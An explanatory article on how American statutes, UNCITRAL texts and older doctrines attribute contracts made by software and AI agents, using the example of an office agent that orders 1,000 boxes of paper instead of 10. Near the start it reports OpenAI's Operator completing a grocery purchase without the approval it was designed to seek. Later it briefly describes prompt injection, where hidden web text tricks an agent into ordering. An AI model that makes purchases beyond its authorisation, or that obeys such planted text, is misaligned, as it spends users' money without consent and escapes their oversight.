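# How software agents gain legal capacities through rules made for other purposes

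## What is a legal capacity, and how could software gain one by accident?

Legal capacity is the ability to hold a right or a duty, or to change legal relations by one's own act. Examples include owning a house, signing a contract and bringing a lawsuit. People and companies have legal capacity, but computer programs officially do not. Programs nevertheless place orders, trade shares and move money, so legislatures and courts have had to decide what legal effect those acts have. They have mostly relied on rules written for other purposes, such as making electronic orders enforceable or letting a company continue after its only owner dies. The same rules now apply to AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with little or no human review of each step.

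In an early example, the technology columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser on its own, to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (The Washington Post, 2025) describes what happened. Operator needed Fowler's logins for grocery services to search, and those logins also gave it access to his saved credit cards. While he was away from the computer, Operator chose a $13.19 carton on Instacart, added a tip, a delivery charge and several fees, and completed the order for $31.43. Fowler found out when his card app sent an alert. OpenAI had designed Operator to ask before any purchase, and the company conceded that the agent had fallen short of its safeguards. The AI Incident Database, a public register of AI failures, dates the purchase to 7 February 2025.

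No human saw the order for eggs before it went through. Operator had no money, so someone else had to pay. Fowler's card was charged, but the cost could have fallen on OpenAI, or on Instacart if there was no valid contract.

In November 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its agents pay merchants once the user has approved each purchase. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, expects that approval step to disappear. She argues that no rule settles who bears the loss when an agent stays within its spending limit but buys the wrong thing. It could be the user who gave a vague instruction, the developer whose model misread it, the merchant, or one of the companies in between. In practice it may well be the user. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* reports that banks treat a purchase by an authorised agent as the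 customer's responsibility, though its only source for this is one technology executive.

Whether the purchase binds anybody to the merchant is a separate question from which of the people and companies behind the program loses money. Wagman's gap is mainly in the second question, while lawyers have been working on the first for decades.

### Whose act is it?

Attribution is the rule that makes a machine's act count as the act of a particular person. It is easy to apply to a vending machine. As Kerr (1999) explained in *Spirits in the Material World*, nobody thinks of buying a chocolate bar as a contract with the machine. The owner makes a standing offer at a stated price, and the buyer accepts it by putting in coins. The owner never hears of the sale but intended those exact terms. Kerr worried about software that works out the terms itself. Such software would generate contracts and not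 just communicate the owner's offer, and it is hard to say that the owner intended terms he could neither see nor predict.

Chopra and White, in *Artificial Agents*, set out five ways to explain such a contract. Two of them give much the same result, so for Fowler's eggs there are four answers:

- If the program is a mere tool, everything it does counts as the user's act, mistakes included. Fowler owes the $31.43.
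- If a standing offer or the outward appearance of agreement is enough, the user owes whatever the other side could reasonably believe he had agreed to. Instacart saw a logged-in customer with a saved card, so Fowler probably owes the money here too.
- If the program is like a human representative, it binds the user only within its authority, real or apparent. Fowler had authorised a search. Instacart would have to argue that by handing over his login he let it believe in something wider.
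- If the program is itself a legal person and went beyond its authority, Fowler owes nothing and Instacart can sue Operator, which owns nothing.

Only the last answer requires the program to be a legal person. Under the other three, a program with no legal standing can still have legal effects on somebody's bank balance.

### Persons, capacities and powers

A legal person is an entity that the law treats as a holder of rights and duties in its own name. It can typically own property, sue and be sued. The term "legal capacity" is used less consistently. Kurki (2023), in *Legal Personhood*, points out that in civil-law countries it traditionally means the bare ability to hold rights, which even a baby has, while disability lawyers often use it to mean the ability to make one's own legal decisions. The definition at the head of this section covers both meanings.

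The active half is more exactly called a power, a term the American jurist Wesley Newcomb Hohfeld used in 1913 when he separated the different meanings of the word "right". Some rights are claims, which match a duty on someone else: a lender's claim to repayment matches the borrower's duty to repay. Others are only permissions. In Kurki's example, Jane may look into her neighbour's garden from her house, but the neighbour may also put up a fence. A power is the ability to change legal relations. Someone who receives an offer has the power to turn it into a contract by accepting, and the person who made the offer is exposed to that change even if he no longer wants the contract. Hohfeld described agency in the same way. The person who appoints an agent gives the agent powers and accepts being exposed to the legal changes the agent can make with them.

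Hohfeld used the word "power" only for changes in legal relations that are within a human being's control, but other events can change legal relations too. A contract can make a payment depend on the temperature on a given day, for example, without giving the thermometer a legal power. It is unclear whether Operator's click on the order button is more like a signature or a thermometer reading, but a court can make Fowler pay on either view. A separate term, de facto capacity, is therefore useful for an entity's practical ability to produce legal effects when the law gives effect to its acts without recognising it as a person.

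Kurki's own theory makes room for such in-between cases. On the view that most lawyers have held, a legal person is simply anything that holds rights or duties, or that the legal system treats as able to hold them. Kurki thinks this proves too much. Animal welfare laws arguably give animals rights, and slaves in the American South could appeal against criminal convictions, yet hardly anyone classes either as legal persons. He proposes to treat personhood as a bundle of separable "incidents", much as lawyers often treat ownership. Some are passive:

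- protection of life, liberty and bodily integrity
- the ability to own property and to benefit from contracts
- immunity from ownership by others
- standing in court, and recognition as a victim when harmed

The active incidents are the competence to manage all this without a representative, for instance by making contracts, and legal responsibility for one's actions. An infant has the passive incidents, and an ordinary adult has both kinds.

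Kurki admits that the theory blurs the boundary of personhood, where the older view draws a fairly clear line, and not everyone will accept that. But the point that matters for software is that an entity can have one legal capacity without another. That holds even if one rejects the theory, because no lawyer disputes that a baby can own a house but cannot sell it.

Three legal capacities matter most for software: binding someone else, as Operator arguably bound Fowler; holding rights or assets in one's own name; and bearing duties or facing a lawsuit. The baby can hold rights or assets but can't bind anyone else. Trading software at an investment bank can bind the bank, though it has no funds of its own and owes nobody anything. Kurki (2019), in *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*, notes that most of the software's trades happen without human intervention, and that each one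 is made in the bank's name and with the bank's money. The bank must honour them all.

### The Roman slave

That combination is much older than computers. A Roman slave could not own anything or hold a legal claim. If a customer promised him money, the claim belonged to his master. Yet *The Position of Roman Slaves* (Schermaier, 2023) describes how Roman jurists discussed at length when a slave's dealings could benefit or bind the master. They too found slaves hard to classify. One of them, Gaius, listed slaves among persons in one part of his textbook and among things in another.

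Masters also gave slaves funds to run, each known as a *peculium*. Scott (1932), in *The Digest or Pandects*, translated the main texts on it from the emperor Justinian's compilation. These texts define the *peculium* as what the slave keeps separate from the master's accounts, with the master's permission, less anything the slave owes the master. It could include land, goods, debts owed by customers and even other slaves. The master could take all of it back at will.

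A trader whom the slave had not paid could sue the master, who was liable up to the value of the fund. Suppose a slave runs a shop with stock and cash worth 100 gold pieces, owes his master 30, and owes a supplier 90. The supplier can recover 70, because the master's 30 is deducted first. If the master had dishonestly drained the fund, he was also liable for the amount he had removed. If the slave guaranteed a debt unrelated to the fund's business, the master owed nothing on the guarantee.

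Richard Gamauf, in a chapter of Schermaier's volume, explains that slaves had such funds as a matter of household practice long before creditors could bring this lawsuit. The lawsuit became necessary once slaves traded with outsiders. It protected people who did business with slaves, and it left the slaves themselves, in Gamauf's words, "mere de facto holders" of what they managed.

The comparison is only about legal structure. Slaves were human beings, and they wanted the fund for their own reasons, including food, family and sometimes the price of their freedom. The summary also simplifies the Roman law. Some historians credit slaves under the emperors with a partial legal capacity, because a slave whose master's will had directed that he be freed could go to court himself to make the heir comply. In ordinary commerce, though, the first capacity existed without the other two, and it supported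 a good deal of business.

One objection to treating software as a representative is that a program is not a person and so cannot consent. Chopra and White reply that Roman slaves were not legal persons either, yet they made contracts for their masters.

By then the debate was some years old. Lawrence Solum's article "Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences" (1992) is usually taken as its starting point, and Tom Allen and Robin Widdison followed in 1996 with "Can Computers Make Contracts?". Kerr rejected personhood on practical grounds: if the program were a separate person, the human who set it going could escape liability by pointing to it. He preferred to borrow from the law of agency. The dispute is always between the user and the other party, so it should be enough that the user gave the program authority, and the program need not have agreed to anything or known about it. Chopra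 and White also found personhood unnecessary for contracts. They parted from Kerr on whether older doctrine could cope. In their view a program can act on its own and still be predictable, as a good employee is, and ordinary contract rules fail only when it behaves erratically. (Their 2011 book, *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents*, went further into what personhood for software might involve.)

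### Rules made for something else

If software can have legal effects without being a legal person, its capacities can grow without any legislature voting on personhood. An incidental doctrine is a legal rule that its makers adopted for another purpose but that also determines what software can do in law. The less they were thinking about software, the more incidental the doctrine is.

Sometimes a rule's drafters were not thinking about autonomous software at all. An American model statute lets a limited liability company exist for up to ninety days without any members, to cover events such as the death of a sole owner. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that a founder could waive the ninety-day limit, withdraw, and leave a program in control indefinitely. In a 2019 chapter, Kurki treats this as a thought experiment, without claiming that the legal argument is correct.

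In other cases, the drafters foresaw the problem and left it to the courts, as the official comments to the 1999 American model law on electronic transactions did for programs that learn. "By accident" is not quite right for these cases, because the drafters knowingly put off the decision.

Lawmakers can also address the question directly. In 2017 a committee of the European Parliament proposed that the European Commission consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause. In 2024 Utah's legislature barred public bodies from recognising an AI system as a legal person. Even deliberate wording can grant less than it seems to. Virginia gives delivery robots on the pavement "all the rights and responsibilities applicable to a pedestrian", but the same statute also gives rights to bicycles. Kurki reads the phrase as shorthand for applying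 pedestrian traffic rules to the robots. A driver who crushed one would presumably compensate its owner rather than the robot.

Legislatures write in general terms, and courts apply those terms to things nobody imagined. An electric scooter does not gain a legal status by accident when a judge decides that it is a vehicle, and the same reasoning probably holds for much of what programs do. It is weaker where a rule depends on an assumption that autonomous software removes. The vending-machine analysis works because the owner has fixed the price. Letting a company go ninety days without members is harmless if a human being will soon take over, and a shop can treat a login as the customer's word as long as the customer is the one clicking.

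## How did American statutes let software form contracts?

By the 1990s, some American manufacturers' computers ordered parts from suppliers' computers without human action at either end. Much of the law was still written for deals recorded on signed paper. Section 2-201 of the Uniform Commercial Code, the model statute behind most states' sales law, makes a sale of goods for $500 or more unenforceable unless the defendant signed something in writing. *A Neo Institutional Paradigm for Contracts formed in Cyberspace* quotes this section, whose rule descends from an English statute of 1677. Lawyers could not be sure that an email or a database entry counted as a writing.

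Automated ordering also raised doubts about whether the parties had agreed to anything, as a contract requires. A buyer who regretted an order could argue that they had not, because one computer had accepted another's offer with no person involved.

American statutes let software form contracts mainly through the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA), a 1999 model statute from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. The states appoint the commissioners, whose model statutes become law only where a state legislature enacts them. Legislatures adopted UETA quickly, with Gabriel (2000), in *The New United States Uniform Electronic Transactions Act*, counting twenty-three states by December 2000. The law firm Proskauer now lists the District of Columbia and every state except New York as having adopted it.

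Gabriel, who sat on the drafting committee, describes the act as procedural, meant to let people do electronically what they had been doing on paper. The committee found very few places where the existing rules of proof and contract formation were inadequate. Winn and Pullen (1999), in *Despatches from the Front*, report that the committee cut early provisions on contract formation because they went beyond procedure. They give the clause on contracts between programs as an example of a deleted provision, but it appears in the final text as section 14.

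### The order for 1,000 boxes

Suppose the manager of a small office tells an AI agent to buy 10 boxes of paper at $60 each. The agent orders 1,000 from a supplier's website, which accepts the order automatically. The manager expected to pay $600, but the bill is $60,000.

Several of the office's possible excuses fail. Under section 7 of UETA, nobody can escape a contract merely because it is electronic, and an electronic record counts as a writing. Section 2-201 of the Uniform Commercial Code limits enforcement to the quantity in the written record, but this doesn't help the office because the record shows 1,000 boxes rather than 10. UETA applies only between parties who have agreed to deal electronically, but their conduct can prove that agreement. The National Conference gives ordering books from a website as an example.

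The definitions in section 2 are broad too. An "electronic agent" is a program or other automated means used to start or respond to an action without review by an individual. This covers both the office's AI agent and the supplier's website, even if the website only checks stock. An "automated transaction" is one in which no individual ordinarily reviews the actions of at least one party. A purchase through ChatGPT Wallet would therefore be an automated transaction even if the user approved it, as long as the shop's side ran without human review.

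The name "electronic agent" is a little misleading. In agency law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else, but the commissioners describe an electronic agent as a tool with "no independent volition of its own". They also define a transaction as occurring between persons. When an AI agent orders paper for an office, the parties are the office and the supplier, and the AI agent owes neither of them anything.

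### Where the intention comes from

Under section 14, two parties' electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the resulting terms. The Massachusetts General Court's version, *Automated transactions; contracts*, is almost word for word the same. The office therefore cannot argue that the contract fails because no one was thinking about paper when the order went through. In its official comment on the section, the National Conference explains that "the requisite intention flows from the programing and use of the machine".

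For an online bookshop this is almost literally true. The shop set the prices and wrote the program to sell at those prices, so it intended each sale, as the owner of a vending machine does. The paper order is the harder kind of case that worried Kerr, because the software works out the terms. The developer who programmed the AI agent had no intentions about paper, and the manager who used it intended to buy 10 boxes, so nobody intended to buy 1,000.

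The comment makes more sense as a rule about responsibility, under which someone who sets a machine to make contracts has shown all the intent the law requires. Section 14 fits that reading, since it allows a contract to exist even if nobody knew its terms. But the section provides only that a contract "may be formed", and its last paragraph leaves the terms to ordinary contract law. Under that law, American courts generally consider what one side's words and conduct would convey to a reasonable person on the other side. An order for 1,000 boxes looks normal from a large university, but if it comes from a four-person office that has bought 10 boxes a month for years, the supplier may have trouble showing that it reasonably took the order at face value.

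### Whose order was it?

Under section 9 of UETA, an electronic record or signature is attributable to a person "if it was the act of the person", which the other side may prove in any way it can. In the comments, the National Conference counts what a person's electronic agent does as that person's act. In one of its examples, a business programs a computer to send a purchase order when stock falls within certain parameters, so the order and the signature on it are attributable to the business.

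The supplier would rely on that example. The office would reply that the only parameter it gave was 10 boxes, and that 1,000 fell outside it. Who is right depends on whether "parameters" means the user's instructions or the limits built into the program, and in 1999 there was little reason to separate the two. Gabriel's account favours the supplier. He calls section 9 a modest rule concerned only with whether the person's acts were causally connected to the record. The manager's instruction caused the order, so the order is the office's. The office's intent matters only later, when a court decides the order's legal effect.

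Causation works less well as a test if somebody has interfered. A web page might contain hidden text that tricks the AI agent into ordering 1,000 boxes, an attack known as prompt injection. The commissioners expected people to dispute attribution by claiming that a hacker had intervened, and they suggested security procedures such as codes and callbacks as evidence of who had sent a message. Those procedures would not help much here, because the order came from the office's own agent, logged in with the office's password.

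The act also leaves some doubt about whose tool a modern AI agent is. According to the comment, section 9 ensures that the law ascribes a record to "the person operating or programing the machine", never to the machine. A manufacturer in 1999 could easily do both, but when an office rents an AI agent from a developer, the office operates it and the developer programs it. The commissioners' preface suggests that the agent is the office's tool, because it says the actions of such machines "will bind the user of the machine". However, no section of the act states this rule, and a few paragraphs earlier the commissioners leave attribution to other law.

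### Undoing a mistake

Section 10 deals with errors and at first seems to fit the paper order. In the commissioners' example, a buyer sends an order for 100 widgets, but the buyer's computer system turns it into 1,000. The commissioners call this a "change". If the buyer had typed 1,000 by accident, it would be an "error".

Three rules follow:

- If the parties agreed on a procedure for catching errors, and only one of them followed it, that party can undo a mistake that the other would have caught by following it too. Suppose the supplier had promised to telephone before accepting any order above $5,000, and didn't. The office could cancel, provided it had kept its own side of the arrangement.
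- An individual who makes a mistake when dealing with someone else's electronic agent can undo it if the program gave no chance to prevent or correct the mistake. He must notify the other side promptly, take reasonable steps to return what he received, and not have benefited from it.
- In every other case the ordinary law of mistake applies, together with the parties' contract if it deals with the matter.

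The individual's right covers employees as well as consumers, and a shop can't remove it in its terms and conditions. A manager who typed 1,000 by mistake on a website with no confirmation screen could send the paper back. She could not use this right if her AI agent had made the mistake, because the National Conference limits it to human error and classes an electronic agent's mistake as a "system error".

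The commissioners hoped that the right would encourage businesses to show customers a summary of the order before completing it. An AI agent can click through that screen without a person seeing it. The individual still loses the right once the website has offered a chance to correct the error, so the screen continues to protect the supplier but no longer does much to protect the buyer.

That leaves the law of mistake. Section 10 arguably doesn't apply, because it covers changes and errors in transmission and the agent sent the supplier exactly the order it had composed. The result would usually be the same, as the commissioners apply the law of mistake to errors outside transmission too. They refer to the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law. Under its rules, a party can cancel a contract if it alone was mistaken about something basic, stands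 to lose badly by the mistake, and didn't bear the risk of it. In addition, either the other side must have caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or enforcement must be unconscionable.

Both halves of that test are open to argument. The supplier had reason to know of the error if the order was very different from the office's past purchases, though it is harder to say what a supplier "knows" when it also uses a program. The supplier would argue that anyone who lets an AI agent spend money unsupervised accepts the risk that it will make a mistake. Under the commissioners' comment on agreed procedures, the loss falls on whoever was best placed to avoid the error. Here the office could have set a spending limit of $1,000, and the supplier could have queried an order a hundred times the usual size.

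Even if the office loses, it may owe less than $60,000. If it refuses the delivery and the supplier resells the paper at $55 a box, the supplier can normally claim the $5,000 difference plus its extra costs under the Uniform Commercial Code. UETA has no rule on whether the office can then recover anything from the AI agent's developer, so that depends on their contract and on other law.

### The federal act and New York

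Congress passed the E-SIGN Act in June 2000. Nimmer's *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act of 2000* quotes one of the act's sponsors, Representative Bliley, as saying that Congress was simply giving the electronic medium the same legal effect as paper. The act's brief provision on software, section 7001(h) of the U.S. Code's *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*, bars anyone from denying a contract legal effect solely because electronic agents helped to form it, so long as their action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

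In the case of the paper order, this prevents the office from arguing that there is no contract because a program placed the order. The office can still argue that the program's order was not its own. Nimmer, the main drafter of another model statute on electronic contracts, reads the federal act as leaving attribution entirely to the states. In most states a court would then turn to section 9 of UETA. The official comment explains that the section does not alter the existing rules of attribution, so the court would apply the contract and agency law that predates both statutes.

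The federal definition of an electronic agent is slightly more precise than UETA's. Under the U.S. Code (2000), a program qualifies if it acts without review by an individual "at the time of the action or response", even if someone sets a budget beforehand or checks the receipt afterwards.

A state can replace the rules of the federal E-SIGN Act by enacting UETA as the commissioners approved it. Nimmer thinks that only an unmodified version qualifies, and he notes that several states had made changes, with California's being extensive. Which act applies matters less than it might for electronic agents, because both acts protect contracts formed by these agents and neither settles whom an agent's actions should be attributed to in a hard case.

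New York has its own Electronic Signatures and Records Act. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, courts have noted that the state legislature incorporated the substantive terms of E-SIGN into New York law. E-SIGN also applies there directly to interstate commerce, which includes practically any internet purchase. A New York office disputing the paper order would start from section 7001(h) and then argue about attribution under the state's general law. It would not have UETA's special right to undo a mistake.

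### Virginia's "electronic mistake"

The commissioners finished a second model statute at the same annual meeting in July 1999. The Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA) covers software licences and online information. According to Winn and Pullen, it began as a proposed part of the Uniform Commercial Code and became a separate act when it looked unlikely to win the required approval of the American Law Institute. The commissioners went ahead over the objections of consumer groups, publishers, the entertainment industry and parts of the software industry. Virginia enacted UCITA in 2000, and it took effect on 1 July 2001, according to FindLaw's *Enactment of UCITA in Virginia*.

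UCITA does not cover office paper. A sale of paper in Virginia falls under the state's version of UETA, where the Code of Virginia's *Automated transactions* has the same rule on contracts between electronic agents as the Massachusetts statute. Winn and Pullen thought courts might still borrow UCITA's rules when people buy goods electronically. UCITA does cover software licences. Suppose the office's AI agent was meant to buy 10 of them at $60 but bought 1,000 from another program.

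The Code of Virginia's *Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act* (2000) is much more explicit than UETA about who is bound. A person who uses an electronic agent that he has selected "is bound by the operations of the electronic agent", whether or not anyone reviewed them. UETA's preface states this rule, but its sections never quite do. The supplier still has to prove that the agent was the office's, but the office can't then disown the order by arguing that the agent exceeded its instructions.

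Under UCITA, as enacted in the Code of Virginia, two electronic agents form a contract when their operations indicate acceptance, but a court may grant "appropriate relief" if those operations resulted from "fraud, electronic mistake, or the like". The act's definitions do not include "electronic mistake". An agent that turns an order for 10 licences into one for 1,000 is presumably an example, and "appropriate relief" seems broad enough for a judge to reduce the order to 10 instead of cancelling it. A separate defence for "electronic error" is narrower, covering only consumers and only errors in messages they created.

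UCITA's formal rules might also help the office. A contract worth $5,000 or more generally requires an authenticated record, which is roughly a signed one. The $60,000 purchase would need such a record unless the licences ran for a year or less, but the $600 purchase would not. The agent's own electronic authentication would probably be enough, though, since it also binds the office.

In places UCITA comes close to treating the program as a participant. An electronic agent can "manifest assent" to terms if it had an opportunity to review them, which means the seller presented them so that a "reasonably configured electronic agent" could react to them. The drafters created this standard as a software counterpart to the reasonable person long used in contract law. The program gains no rights from these rules, and its assent binds the person who selected the program.

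### The comment about machines that learn

UETA has no equivalent of Virginia's relief for electronic mistake or of the United Nations' later rule on unexpected actions by automated systems. In a comment on the definition of an electronic agent, the National Conference explains that the act assumes a program that can work only within its preset instructions. It then quotes Allen and Widdison's article on programs that might learn from experience, modify their own instructions and devise new ones. The Conference thought such programs might appear within the useful life of the act, in which case "courts may construe the definition of electronic agent accordingly".

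It is unclear how courts were supposed to act on this invitation. The definition already covers any program that acts without review, so it includes AI agents. A judge could read the comment as reassurance that programs that learn are still electronic agents and that their contracts are still valid. Another judge could reason that the commissioners made users responsible because tools have no volition, and that an autonomous program is no longer a tool in that sense. She might then treat the program like an employee who had exceeded his authority, and hold the office to 10 boxes or to none. The only purpose given in the comment is "to recognize such new capabilities", which is compatible with either result.

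The commissioners therefore knowingly left this to the courts. In another comment they encouraged judges to apply the act to "new and unforeseen technologies and practices". They also had a possible safeguard available in UCITA, which came from the same body at the same meeting. The most likely reason they left it out of UETA is that UETA was supposed to be minimal, and relief for mistakes belonged to the general law.

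The legislatures enacted only the text of UETA's sections. The remark about learning machines appears only in the drafters' comments, which courts usually consult but need not follow. Legislators who voted for UETA were voting to give electronic orders and signatures the same legal effect as paper ones. For the states, the rule is therefore fully an incidental doctrine, and it now lets an AI agent commit an office to a purchase that nobody there has seen.

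The commissioners also delegated little to the courts, giving them a definition to reinterpret but no factors to weigh and no list of remedies. A judge hearing the paper case would probably leave the definition alone and decide the case under the law of mistake.

### AI agents in court

Courts have not settled how these sections apply to AI agents. Proskauer treats whether purchases by an AI tool are enforceable as a basic legal question and works towards an answer mainly from UETA's provisions. The case law on online agreements is more developed, but it concerns people who do the clicking themselves.

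One leading case is *Kauders v. Uber*, which the highest court of Massachusetts decided in 2021. The National Consumer Law Center's guide *Challenging Electronic Assent* reports the court's view that online contracts must "reflect the touchstones of regular contract law". Clicking a button feels less solemn than signing a document, and the party that wants to enforce an agreement must prove that the other party agreed to it. Courts in such cases examine the screen's design and ask whether a reasonable user would have noticed the terms and understood that clicking meant accepting them.

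That test is hard to apply when an AI agent does the clicking. Suppose the paper supplier's website links to terms that impose a 25% restocking fee, and the office returns the 1,000 boxes, for a fee of $15,000. The manager never saw the page, but the AI agent may have processed every word of it, including small grey print that a human customer would have missed. Under section 14, Massachusetts law allows a contract even if no individual reviewed its terms, but the section doesn't settle which terms are in it. A judge could treat the office as knowing whatever the agent processed, as she might if an employee had read the page. She could also ask whether a human customer would have noticed the link, and refuse to enforce the fee if not. Virginia's test of the reasonably configured electronic agent was written for this situation, but it applies to software and online information, so it wouldn't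 cover the paper.

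## How have the United Nations texts on electronic contracts treated machines?

Many countries outside the United States based their electronic contract rules on texts from the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), which the General Assembly set up in 1966 to make national trade laws more alike. UNCITRAL publishes model laws, which a legislature may copy, change or ignore, as the American states may with UETA. It also drafts conventions, which are treaties that bind only the countries that join them. Many of those countries must pass a statute before their courts can apply a convention.

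UNCITRAL wrote rules on contracts made by machines in 1996, 2005 and 2024, and had modern AI in mind only for the 2024 rules.

### Orders between computers

The 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce addressed much the same problem as UETA three years later. According to the summary *UNCITRAL Model Law on Electronic Commerce*, it aimed to treat paper and electronic information equally, because businesses could not agree between themselves to set aside a statute that required paper. UNCITRAL counts legislation based on or influenced by the Model Law in 88 states.

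Article 13 covers disputes over who sent a message. Between sender and recipient, a message counts as the sender's if it came from someone with authority to act for the sender, or from an information system that the sender or someone acting on the sender's behalf programmed to operate automatically. UNCITRAL (2025), in the guide to its newest model law, explains that article 13 was meant for cases where the person named as the sender might not have sent the message. The drafters were thinking of impostors and of companies whose computers exchanged standard orders.

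The office's AI agent from the paper example fits article 13 badly, because a developer programmed it for many customers and not on behalf of this office in particular. A court would probably stretch the wording to cover the office, which would then be in a weak position. The same article lets the recipient treat a message as what the sender intended to send, unless the recipient should have noticed an error that arose in transmission. The order for 1,000 boxes reached the supplier exactly as the agent had sent it, so that exception would not help the office.

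### Websites and typing errors

The 2005 Electronic Communications Convention applies to contracts between businesses in different countries. Under article 12, a contract does not fail merely because no human reviewed what the parties' automated systems did. Section 14 of UETA contains a similar rule. The convention has no article on attributing a system's actions to a person, but in its explanatory note UNCITRAL attributes them to the person on whose behalf the system operates. Delegates took up this idea again in UNCITRAL's *Report of Working Group IV (Electronic Commerce)* (2022).

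Article 14 protects a human being who makes a typing error on another party's automated system. If the system gave her no chance to correct the error, she can withdraw the part of the message that contains it. She must tell the other side as soon as possible and must not have benefited from the goods.

Ontario's Electronic Commerce Act of 2000 protects consumers as well as business buyers. Suppose the office manager herself types 1,000 instead of 10 on a website with no confirmation screen. The supplier cannot enforce the sale if she reports the error promptly, returns or destroys the boxes as the supplier instructs, and gains no material benefit from them. But the act, like article 14 and UETA's equivalent, covers only errors by an individual, so it would not help her if her AI agent had made the mistake.

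The convention has had less success than the 1996 model law. According to UNCITRAL (2025), Singapore has joined the convention, but the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom have not.

### The person who uses the system

The third text, the Model Law on Automated Contracting, began in 2018, when the Czech government proposed that UNCITRAL monitor the legal side of smart contracts and AI. UNCITRAL adopted the model law by consensus in July 2024. That December, the General Assembly recommended it to all states in a resolution, *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), passed without a vote.

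The definition of an "automated system" covers any computer system that can act without a human having to review its actions or intervene. The system may be "non-deterministic", meaning that the same input can produce different outputs. UNCITRAL chose this wording to include AI without naming it. The rules cover a contract's whole life, so an AI agent might also modify the office's supply contract, terminate it, or start a dispute procedure under it.

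If a country has enacted the whole text and the office and its supplier are both in that country, the contract is not invalid merely because no human reviewed the order. Article 7 then determines whose order it was.

If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing orders, that procedure applies. The supplier might have terms under which every order from a customer's account counts as the customer's own. If the office accepted those terms, an order from its account would probably count as its own.

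Without such a procedure, the order belongs to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". UNCITRAL explains that this should be the person with the strongest link to the action. A court could consider who deployed the system, who controlled its operating parameters and who benefits, along with the nature of the contract and the parties' usual practice. Here nearly all of these factors link the order to the office. The developer has some control over how the agent behaves, but did not want any paper. The 2024 text therefore mostly removes the doubt that UETA leaves about whether an AI agent is its user's tool or its developer's. The office can still make a claim against the developer under other law.

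The office's last argument against attribution would be that it asked for 10 boxes and never expected 1,000. That argument might succeed under UETA, but it fails under article 7, because an unexpected outcome alone does not defeat attribution.

### When the supplier should have known

Article 8 may still rescue the office. The article is in square brackets, which mark it as optional for states that want a specific rule on unexpected actions. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the supplier cannot rely on the order if both of these conditions hold:

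- The office could not reasonably have expected the agent to place it.
- The supplier knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the office did not expect it.

The first condition concerns this particular order, so the supplier would have a weak argument in saying that everyone knows AI agents make mistakes. UNCITRAL reports a view from the drafting sessions that an action is unexpected if the party would have refused the contract, or insisted on fundamentally different terms, had it known of the action in advance. The office would have refused to buy 1,000 boxes. The supplier would have a stronger argument if the developer had warned customers that the agent often got quantities wrong.

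The second condition depends on what the supplier could have known. If the office has four employees and has bought 10 boxes a month for years, the supplier should probably have realised that something was wrong. If the office is a new customer, the supplier may have no reason to doubt an order for 1,000 boxes, in which case the office owes $60,000.

This condition is harder to apply when the supplier's website accepts the order automatically. No employee knew anything, although the purchase history was in the supplier's database. UNCITRAL suggests asking what a reasonable person in the supplier's position would have known. That probably helps the office, but a judge would still have to decide whether to assume that this person had read the database.

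An American court applying the law of mistake would reach a similar result in many cases. The difference is clearest when the supplier should have noticed the error but the office was also careless, for instance by giving the agent no spending limit. In America, the office may lose because it bore the risk of the mistake. Article 8 has no separate condition about who bore that risk, so the supplier would have to argue that a careless office could reasonably have expected such an order. That is harder to argue, so under article 8 the office is more likely to avoid being bound by the order.

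The American rules are more generous in one respect, because they can release the office if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable, even if the supplier had no reason to suspect a mistake. Article 8 does not help in that case, but it leaves the country's own law of mistake in place, so the office can try both. In a country that omits article 8, the office has only the general law, much as it would under UETA.

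Article 8 only stops the supplier from relying on the order for 1,000 boxes. It doesn't turn the order into one for 10, though a Virginia judge perhaps could under that state's rule on electronic mistakes in software licences.

It does cover prompt injection, which UETA handles poorly. If the supplier planted the hidden text that made the agent order 1,000 boxes, it knew that the office did not expect the order, so it cannot rely on the order. If a stranger hid the text in a product review, the supplier may be innocent. The office would then have to pay, unless the size of the order should have made the supplier suspicious.

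A supplier can avoid much of this by writing its own terms, because the parties can agree to depart from article 8. UNCITRAL favours such agreements because they let businesses plan. That makes sense for two companies that trade every day under a negotiated contract, but a small office that clicks through a website's terms may lose its protection without noticing, unless a separate law on unfair terms applies.

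If a supplier promises delivery within a week and its warehouse program never dispatches the boxes, Article 10 prevents the supplier from escaping responsibility merely because a program was in charge. The same applies if the program's actions break a law on consumer rights or personal data.

### What the drafters turned down

At a meeting in Vienna in late 2022, delegates first considered a different rule, which would have attributed a system's output to its "operator", meaning the person who controls the system and benefits from it. The rule was unworkable because an online platform may control a system that thousands of buyers and sellers use to make contracts with each other, yet not be a party to any of those contracts. Under an operator test, the developer of the office's AI agent might also have been treated as the buyer of the paper.

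UNCITRAL also records a suggestion that operators should be able to disown an erroneous output if they had taken all reasonable measures to prevent it. An office that had tested its agent and set sensible limits might then not have been bound by the order, even if the supplier could not have spotted the error. Opponents argued that the law of mistake should govern errors, without a special exception for automated contracts. They added that a clear rule on attribution would give operators a reason to prevent errors. The drafters left the exception out of article 7. Article 8 gives some of the same relief, but it depends on what each side could expect or know rather than on how careful the operator was.

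Three other proposals failed or became weaker:

- One was a rule for working out what a party intends or knows when a program acts for it. Delegates suggested looking at the system's design and the circumstances in which the party put it to work, which resembles UETA's comment that intention comes from programming and use. UNCITRAL left the matter to judges.
- Another was a duty to disclose information before a contract, such as the fact that the other side is using a machine. Article 9 merely preserves any such duty in other laws.
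- The third would have made operators ensure that their systems comply with the law. Article 10 replaced it, and it applies only after something has gone wrong.

### Stronger protection for consumers

The European Law Institute, an independent non-profit that drafts proposals for European law, has written rules that give consumers more protection. Its members adopted them on 15 April 2025, according to the institute's *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025). The rules cover the consumer's contract with the company that supplies an AI assistant and the contracts the consumer makes through the assistant.

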